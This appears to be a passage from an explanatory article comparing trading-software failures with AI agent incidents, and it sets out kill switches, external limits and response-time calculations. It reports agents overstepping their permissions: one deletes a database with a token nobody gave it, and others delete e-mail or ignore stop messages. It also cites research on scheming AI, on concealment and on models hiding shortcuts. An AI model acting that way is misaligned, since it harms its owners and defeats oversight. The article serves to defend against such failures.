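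| | Permission | Duration | Loss | Could it be undone? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Send orders without a limit on the total | About 45 minutes | $461.1 million | Only in six stocks | Knight or the NYSE |
| PocketOS | Delete anything in the Railway account | Nine seconds | Three months of records, for about two days | Yes, from the provider's copies | Nothing, as the deletion was complete |
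| Yue's inbox | Read and delete e-mail | At least three minutes | An unknown number of e-mails | Probably, from the trash | Yue ended the process |
| Lobstar Wilde | Send everything in the wallet | One transfer | Tokens valued at $40,000 to $450,000 | No | Nothing, as the transfer was complete |

Knight's loss built up through many small trades, so stopping the router at any point would have prevented the rest. Yue's agent also worked through the inbox in steps. In both cases a kill switch was worth having, and a faster one would have prevented more damage.

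In the PocketOS and Lobstar Wilde incidents, a single action did all the damage. Even a perfect kill switch with an alert person beside it would not have helped, because the first visible sign of trouble was the action that completed the damage. Only protection already in place can help in such cases: a limit on what the agent can do, a delay before the action takes effect, or a backup the agent cannot reach.

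Any of the three would have helped PocketOS. A token that worked only for web domains would have prevented the deletion, and a separate, recent backup would have reduced it to a nuisance. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website, keeping the volume recoverable for 48 hours, but deletions made by a program took effect at once. Because Crane knew about the deletion within ten minutes, the same delay would have left almost two full days to undo it.

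After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs. The delay works very well for deletions, which are rarely urgent, and requires little more than two extra days of storage. It would be useless for most trading, because market conditions can change too much in 48 hours for the order to still make sense.

A limit on the size of each action is more suitable for payments, because it splits one large loss into many small ones. If Pash had capped the bot's transfers at $500 each and ten an hour, it could still have sent its usual tips, but giving away $250,000 would have taken 500 transfers over 50 hours. Pash, whose phone was soon full of messages about the mistake, would have had time to stop it. The cap on the number of transfers matters as much as the cap on their size, and a similar cap on the number of orders would have mattered at Knight.

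### Stops inside and outside the agent

Yue's messages failed because they went to the agent itself. An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. A message from the user enters this loop as more text. The software may hold it back until the current series of commands has finished. Once the model receives the message, it must still interpret it correctly and stop issuing commands.

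Ending the process stops the loop without the model's cooperation, so it works even if the model has lost its instructions, misunderstood them or is pursuing another goal. This makes it much more reliable than a message telling the model to stop, for the same reason that disconnecting Knight's router would have been more reliable than repairing it.

Crane describes another case in which a message failed to stop an agent. In December 2025, a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. The software around a model can therefore fail too, but its makers can find and fix such a bug and test that it is gone. Verifying that a model will obey every future message is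 harder.

Safety rules in an agent's instructions have the same weakness as stop messages. PocketOS had written such rules for its project, and Cursor had its own. Crane concluded that these instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the real limits belong in the systems that carry out the agent's commands. This seems right, but written rules are still worth having because they may prevent many mistakes that never become public, and they can cover situations nobody has programmed a block for.

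Stopping an agent from outside can also fail to stop all the damage. Ending its process does not recall commands it has already sent, and any servers it has rented will keep running up charges. Revoking the agent's access to an account can be more thorough, but the owner has to know which credentials the agent is using. At PocketOS, the agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task.

Users must also be able to reach a control that stops the agent from outside. Yue could send the agent messages by phone but could not shut it down that way. Google lets people use any device to withdraw a program's access to their account, which might have been quicker than running to the computer, depending on how Yue had connected the agent. Few people would think of this while their inbox was disappearing, so anyone who leaves an agent running should work out beforehand how to cut it off remotely,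 and try it once.

### Limits and kill switches for trading agents

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, chosen from 127 papers, and found none with a halt that bypasses the model. This suggests that designers have paid little attention to such halts. In TradingAgents, the most popular design, a risk team can overrule a dangerous trade, but the team consists of language models that debate the trade first.

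TradingAgents, in which agents debate before deciding, took more than 240 seconds to reach a decision in its fastest configuration. HanMag's entire failure lasted 143 seconds, and Knight's router added an average of almost $600 million to the firm's position every four minutes.

Seven of the 15 designs have published code, and none of it enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a number the model writes in its report. The paper on another design, QuantAgent, describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the published code contains neither.

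None of the published programs can send an order to a broker, which makes these findings less alarming. The programs are research prototypes, and a paper may not mention a control that a working product would have. American brokers must also apply their own pre-trade limits to customers' orders. However, TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough measure of interest, and anyone who connects it to a brokerage account has to add the missing limits.

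The simulations by Wang and Saxena give some guidance on which controls to add. One control, the fast path, froze new orders for ten minutes if the price fell unusually sharply within a minute. Another, the hard limits, capped the size of each agent's position and stopped the agent from trading once it had lost 3% of that position. With 400 agents and no controls, a fake headline pushed the price down by about 9.6% on average. The fast path alone reduced the average fall to 1.1%. The hard limits alone were less effective because the agents sold on the headline before they had lost anything, and 6% of runs still ended in a crash.

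When the researchers replaced the halt with a stop-loss that sold the agent's shares, 400 of 450 simulated shocks turned into price collapses of more than half, because each round of sales triggered another. A loss limit shared by many similar agents should therefore stop them from trading rather than make them sell. This matters much less for a single small agent, whose sales barely move the price.

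Faster models worsened a crash that had started elsewhere. Prices fell 36% when agents that sold on falling prices made decisions every 60 seconds, compared with 17% when they made them every 240 seconds. With both controls, prices fell about 9%, the same as with no agents.

Even in a calm market, the fast path halted agents based on Google's Gemini model 2.4 times an hour. At ten minutes each, those halts would take up 40% of the trading day, which few firms would accept. A looser threshold cut them to 1.5 an hour and protected the market nearly as well. The crashes depended partly on the agents' timing. When each agent traded on its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600.

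Commercial services have some limits outside the model. Robinhood (2026) makes customers connect their agents to a dedicated account, which they fund separately. This limit is simple and effective because the agent cannot access the customer's other savings, although the loss could exceed the balance if the agent could borrow or sell certain options. Customers also get a notification of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time, but those features only help if the agent trades slowly enough for someone to react.

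Customers have good reason to use such limits. Finder examined the terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, and found that all five make customers bear the loss if an agent makes a bad trade. The US Securities Investor Protection Corporation does not cover such losses either, because it only replaces assets that go missing when a broker fails.

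## How far the comparison between trading software and AI agents holds

Writers on AI risk have cited trading failures for at least ten years. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), a timeline of AI failures, blamed the flash crash of 2010 on "AI stock trading software", although the sale that set it off followed a simple rule about trading volume. Later writers mostly treat these programs as a warning about AI rather than as examples of it. The comparison holds fairly well for how fast losses grow and how slowly people respond, but it is little help in judging how likely an AI system is to go wrong.

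### What writers on AI risk infer from the cases

The simplest lesson is that automated systems can fail quickly. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) cited Knight and a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot as evidence of this in *Deployment corrections*, which proposed ways for an AI company to restrict or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. They inferred that a company without automatic responses would find it extremely hard to keep up, and recommended learning from circuit breakers in finance and automatic shutdowns in nuclear plants.

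One hypothetical case suggests that an automatic stop can also be slow. At 1 a.m. a model starts diverting other customers' computing power to its own task, and about 15% of its answers no longer match the questions. The company's system cuts off most customers once they have marked 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. But people see only a tenth of the bad answers, because software reads the rest. If the 3% refers to all answers, the system would not trigger until about 30% were bad, which takes roughly two hours. A direct check on the model's activity could have worked much sooner because it would not have depended on complaints.

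The website AI and Faith quotes Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, as saying that Knight shows "the risk of using an autonomous system in a high-stakes application", especially when people cannot intervene. The same account is wrong that Knight went bankrupt within 45 minutes, and it repeats the unproven claim that the firm had no kill switch.

Other writers emphasise missing controls. Wang and Saxena call Knight a robustness failure with no attacker, because nothing outside the trading logic stopped the orders. They see a similar danger in published trading agents that contain unused code, such as one whose programmers had disabled its cautious mode. The parallel is loose, because unused code is common and usually harmless. Power Peg was dangerous only because a flag could still switch it on and no limit blocked the router's orders before they reached the exchanges.

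*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes Knight as an early form of the failure where an AI agent acts on a document planted by an attacker. It recommends allowing no important action based on a single unverified input. That would not have helped Knight, because its 212 incoming orders were genuine and the firm needed a check on the orders its router sent out.

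The essayist meelod argues in *Useful Is Not Governable* that Knight had information about the fault, but that this did not lead to control. That lesson fits the SEC's findings better, and the 97 e-mails sent before the market opened are the obvious example.

The flash crash supports a different inference, about many programs acting at once. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies gradual loss of control as an unintended, non-linear risk that involves many agents, and the crash had all three features. The paper acknowledges that nobody lost their life or autonomy in the crash. The damage was also easier to repair than in the paper's own scenario, where AI displaces workers until people can no longer afford basic necessities, and they have little power to reverse it. After the crash, prices recovered within half an hour, and regulators then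 changed the rules. The crash is therefore a reasonable precedent for a sudden failure after years of gradual adoption, but a poor one for people losing the ability to repair the damage.

### The argument from visible failure

Knight's failure also supports a more ambitious argument, which concerns AI systems that might conceal what they are doing:

1. Knight's router had no aims and hid nothing.
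2. The firm could measure the router's effects in real time, and experts were watching.
3. The orders still stopped too late to save the firm's independence.
4. Being able to see a failure therefore does not guarantee a timely stop.
5. A system that hid its actions would be no easier to stop.

Knight's staff could see the effects of the fault but not its cause, which accounts for much of the delay. As with the router, a system can be hard to understand even when nothing is concealed.

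The claim about measurement and experts is weaker, because Knight's risk monitor was unreliable and its staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a system. Knight's case may therefore show only what happens when a badly prepared firm faces a failure. HanMag's losses are harder to blame on poor preparation. Its program stopped after 143 seconds, but by then the firm had lost more than twice its equity. Even a well-prepared firm would have struggled to respond much faster by hand.

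One clear counterexample is enough to show that seeing a fault does not guarantee that people will stop it. It does not follow that people usually fail to stop the faults they see, because firms that notice a fault and disconnect the program within seconds rarely appear in the public record.

The last step is true only if everything else stays the same. Concealment lengthens the response time by delaying detection, but a system that has to stay hidden may also have to act slowly or in small amounts, which lowers the loss rate. Nick Leeson hid losses at Barings for years, whereas nobody could have hidden the 4 million trades Knight made in 45 minutes. A hidden failure could therefore cost more or less than a visible one, depending on which effect is larger. None of the trading programs resisted being shut down, so we can't tell from these cases how much longer it would take to stop an AI system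 that did.

The closest published version of this argument is about whether an AI needs stealth to do serious damage. Google DeepMind had published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In it, the company claimed that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as stealthy as the most capable humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) offered two counterexamples: Knight and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update caused crashes on 8.5 million Windows computers. Both began with an ordinary software change and involved no stealth.

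CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight. Barrett and colleagues define severe harm as a loss of more than $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight lost less than $500 million, while one estimate put the CrowdStrike losses at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Both were accidents, so they show that large losses are possible without stealth, but not that a misaligned model could get a harmful change past the people and systems that check its work.

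### Why AI agents may be harder to stop

A trading program can do only a few things, mainly send and cancel orders, so a firm can constrain it with a few numerical limits. An AI agent may write code, send messages, make purchases and change records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers cannot list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so testing before release will miss some failures and people have to supervise the agent as it works. The trading cases suggest that this supervision will often be too slow without automatic limits.

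Agents can also adapt to obstacles. A faulty router can only send another order when a pre-trade limit rejects one, but an agent may look for a different way to finish its task, as PocketOS's agent did when it found a token in an unrelated file. A company that blocks one method therefore has to consider what else the agent could try.

An agent's behaviour can change after its owner has approved it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) argues that existing controls assume a program will keep following the rules it had when the firm tested it. A firm that retrains its trading agent every month cannot rely on that assumption, and a supplier may change the underlying model without setting off any alert. The criticism applies mainly to tests and approvals, which go out of date, and less to fixed controls such as a $10 million position limit, which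 works just as well after retraining.

The most serious difference may be that trading is unusually easy to measure, which meelod considers the best objection to using finance as a model for AI. A biased hiring system or a misleading medical summary can do harm for months without any price moving, and nobody can set an automatic limit on a loss that nobody is measuring. A firm can still limit what it can count, such as the number of applicants an agent may reject in a day, but the count may have little to do with the harm.

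Trading losses are also partly reversible. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices, IT Brew reports. A firm's capital limits how much it can lose, although HanMag's failure shows that others may have to pay the rest. Other activities lack these protections. An article in Foreign Policy (2018) warned of a "flash war" between automated weapons, because battlefields have no circuit breakers. IT Brew quotes a marketing executive, Peter Atanasoff, who suggests that retailers' agents might rush to order a year's stock from China, driving up prices in marketplaces that cannot pause.

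Wang and Saxena rated AI agents in seven fields on six properties that make a failure worse. These are some of their ratings:

| Field | Irreversibility | Speed of harm | Stealth of harm | Reliance on the model alone for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | High | High | High | High |
| Software engineering | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Healthcare | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Law | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
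| Payments | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Trading was the only field rated high on all six properties. If that is right, the trading cases make other fields look more dangerous than they are, and a law firm, for example, has much more time to catch a mistake than Knight had. Payments do best on the last property because banks already apply transaction limits and fraud checks that an agent cannot override.

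The ratings are judgements, and some are debatable. Software engineering gets only a medium rating for speed, but PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Trading can rate high for stealth even though markets are easy to measure, because a firm can count every trade and still not notice a small manipulation among ordinary price movements.

### Why AI agents may be easier to stop

Agents are often much slower than order routers such as Knight's, which averaged nearly 1,500 executions a second. An agent that waits for a language model to write each command may need several seconds or minutes per step. This gives people more time to intervene, but only if the agent acts one step at a time. An agent can also write a short program and run it at full computer speed. A developer claimed that an agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds; if so, it presumably used such a program.

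An agent might also notice its own mistake. Edge's *A Crisis of Control* presented Knight as a preview of the dangers of software that cannot question its own actions. A language model can at least compare its results with its instructions, and one running Knight's router might have realised that 212 small customer orders did not call for trades in 397 million shares. But it would be unwise to depend on this, because a simple counter could have made the same comparison more reliably, and PocketOS's agent recognised its error only after the deletion.

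If agents can explain what they are doing, diagnosis should take less time. A correct explanation in the first minute could have spared Knight most of its loss. But a wrong explanation might be worse than none, because a misdiagnosis can make the damage worse and people may be quick to believe a fluent account from the system itself. Knight's staff misdiagnosed the fault and, as a result, spread it to more servers. IT Brew cites April 2025 research by Anthropic in which reasoning models frequently did not disclose that they had used outside help or taken shortcuts.

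Finally, an agent can ask before it acts, which Knight's router could not do. This works well when the agent recognises that a step is risky, but PocketOS's agent guessed instead of asking. It is safer for the surrounding software to require approval for certain actions, whether or not the agent has doubts.

Unlike hard limits, these advantages depend mostly on the agent working properly. A company should therefore not rely on them when it decides how much an agent may do.

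### The chance of a fault, the loss rate and the response time

Much of the disagreement about these cases comes from mixing up three quantities. The first is the chance that a fault occurs. The others are the loss rate once it does and the response time. If losses grow at a steady rate, then:

expected loss = chance of a fault × loss rate × response time

The trading cases help show how fast losses accumulate and how long a response takes. They are almost useless for estimating how likely a fault is, because nobody knows how many software updates and trading days passed without one.

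Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, show how easily this can go wrong. They define expected loss as the chance of a failure, multiplied by the chance that the failure leads to harm, multiplied by the average size of the harm. For Knight, they take the loss of $440 million, assume a 0.9 chance of harm and a maximum exposure of $500 million, and solve for the missing number:

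chance of a failure = $440 million ÷ (0.9 × $500 million) ≈ 0.98

They conclude that failure was nearly certain each time Knight installed software. But $440 million was the firm's loss from one update, not its average loss per update. The same method would assign a high chance of failure to almost any firm that had just suffered a disaster. If Knight had installed 500 similar updates and one had failed this way, the estimated chance of failure would be 0.2% per update.

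Srivastava and Sah's estimate of the benefit of better oversight does not depend on this mistake. They calculate that kill switches with a five-minute trigger, together with human approval of unusual orders, would have cut the expected loss by 83%. This reduction comes entirely from lowering the chance of harm from 0.9 to 0.15, so the chance of failure does not affect it. But 0.9 and 0.15 are assumptions too, and they recognise that real estimates would require records of near misses and of how many systems ran without trouble.

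Even perfect records from trading firms would provide little evidence about misalignment. Knight's failure came from a mistake in installing software, and Citigroup's began with a typing error. Neither system had goals that could differ from its owner's, so Knight gives no one a reason to change their view of how likely misaligned AI is. Evidence on that question has to come from studying AI systems.

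The three quantities may also affect one another. Unlike a software bug, a misaligned system might deliberately act when nobody was available to respond. Estimates based on response times in the trading cases would then be too optimistic.

Separating the quantities is still useful, because a company can reduce some of them without knowing the others. Darapaneni and colleagues make this point with a similar formula that multiplies the chance of failure by the value at risk, the agent's authority and how far the failure spreads before someone notices. They present it as a way of thinking rather than a measured law. For example, a company can limit how much its agent may spend without knowing how likely the agent is to fail.

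### How quickly someone would have to stop an agent

Suppose a small company lets an agent buy online advertising and could tolerate a loss of $5,000. The company's software caps each purchase at $500 and allows one every ten seconds, so the agent can spend at most $50 a second. If every purchase is a mistake and none is refundable:

response time allowed = $5,000 ÷ $50 per second = 100 seconds

The agent makes a bad purchase every 10 seconds, starting immediately, so somebody must stop it in under 100 seconds to prevent an eleventh.

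A person could do this only if they were watching, had a working off switch, and were free to use it without first finding the cause. Everbright's trader, who took about two minutes to act, would have been too slow. So would Summer Yue, who noticed the problem with the e-mail agent quickly but needed more than three minutes to end it. An alert when spending reached $2,500 would arrive after 40 seconds and leave one minute to respond.

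It is more practical to start with a realistic response time and work out how fast the agent may spend:

| Situation | Response time | Highest spending rate | Purchases of $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is watching and can stop the agent at once | 100 seconds | $180,000 an hour | One every 10 seconds |
| Staff have as long as the nuclear industry's rule allows | 30 minutes | $10,000 an hour | One every 3 minutes |
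| Staff respond as slowly as Knight did | 45 minutes | $6,667 an hour | One every 4.5 minutes |
| The owner is asleep | 8 hours | $625 an hour | One every 48 minutes |
| The first warning is a billing alert a day later | 24 hours | $208 an hour | One every 2.4 hours |

The last row is slightly too generous, because the owner also needs time to read the alert and act on it.

Limits that slow an agent down can also make it less useful. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, that they work by themselves. An agent that buys advertising once every 48 minutes may still be useful, but a trading agent with the same limit probably would not be. The paper also says that kill switches and reversing earlier actions may not always work for agents, which is another reason not to choose a spending rate that is safe only if the agent can be stopped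 very quickly.

A prepaid budget of $5,000 avoids the problem because the agent cannot spend more, however long people take to respond. The agent will sometimes run out of money while working properly, but the company then loses only some advertising until somebody adds more. The protection disappears if the account refills automatically.

The calculation works only if the company can cap the loss from each action. If the agent rents servers, charges may continue after it stops, so the company has to count the full cost of each rental from the start. Some options trades have no maximum loss. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* found trading systems in which one tool call could open such a position, and no response would be fast enough to prevent that. Another system in the study, Theta Desk, avoided this danger because its language model could veto trades but not start them.

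For some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, even one mistake is too many. No response after the mistake would be fast enough, so the company has to require approval before each such action or block the agent from taking it.
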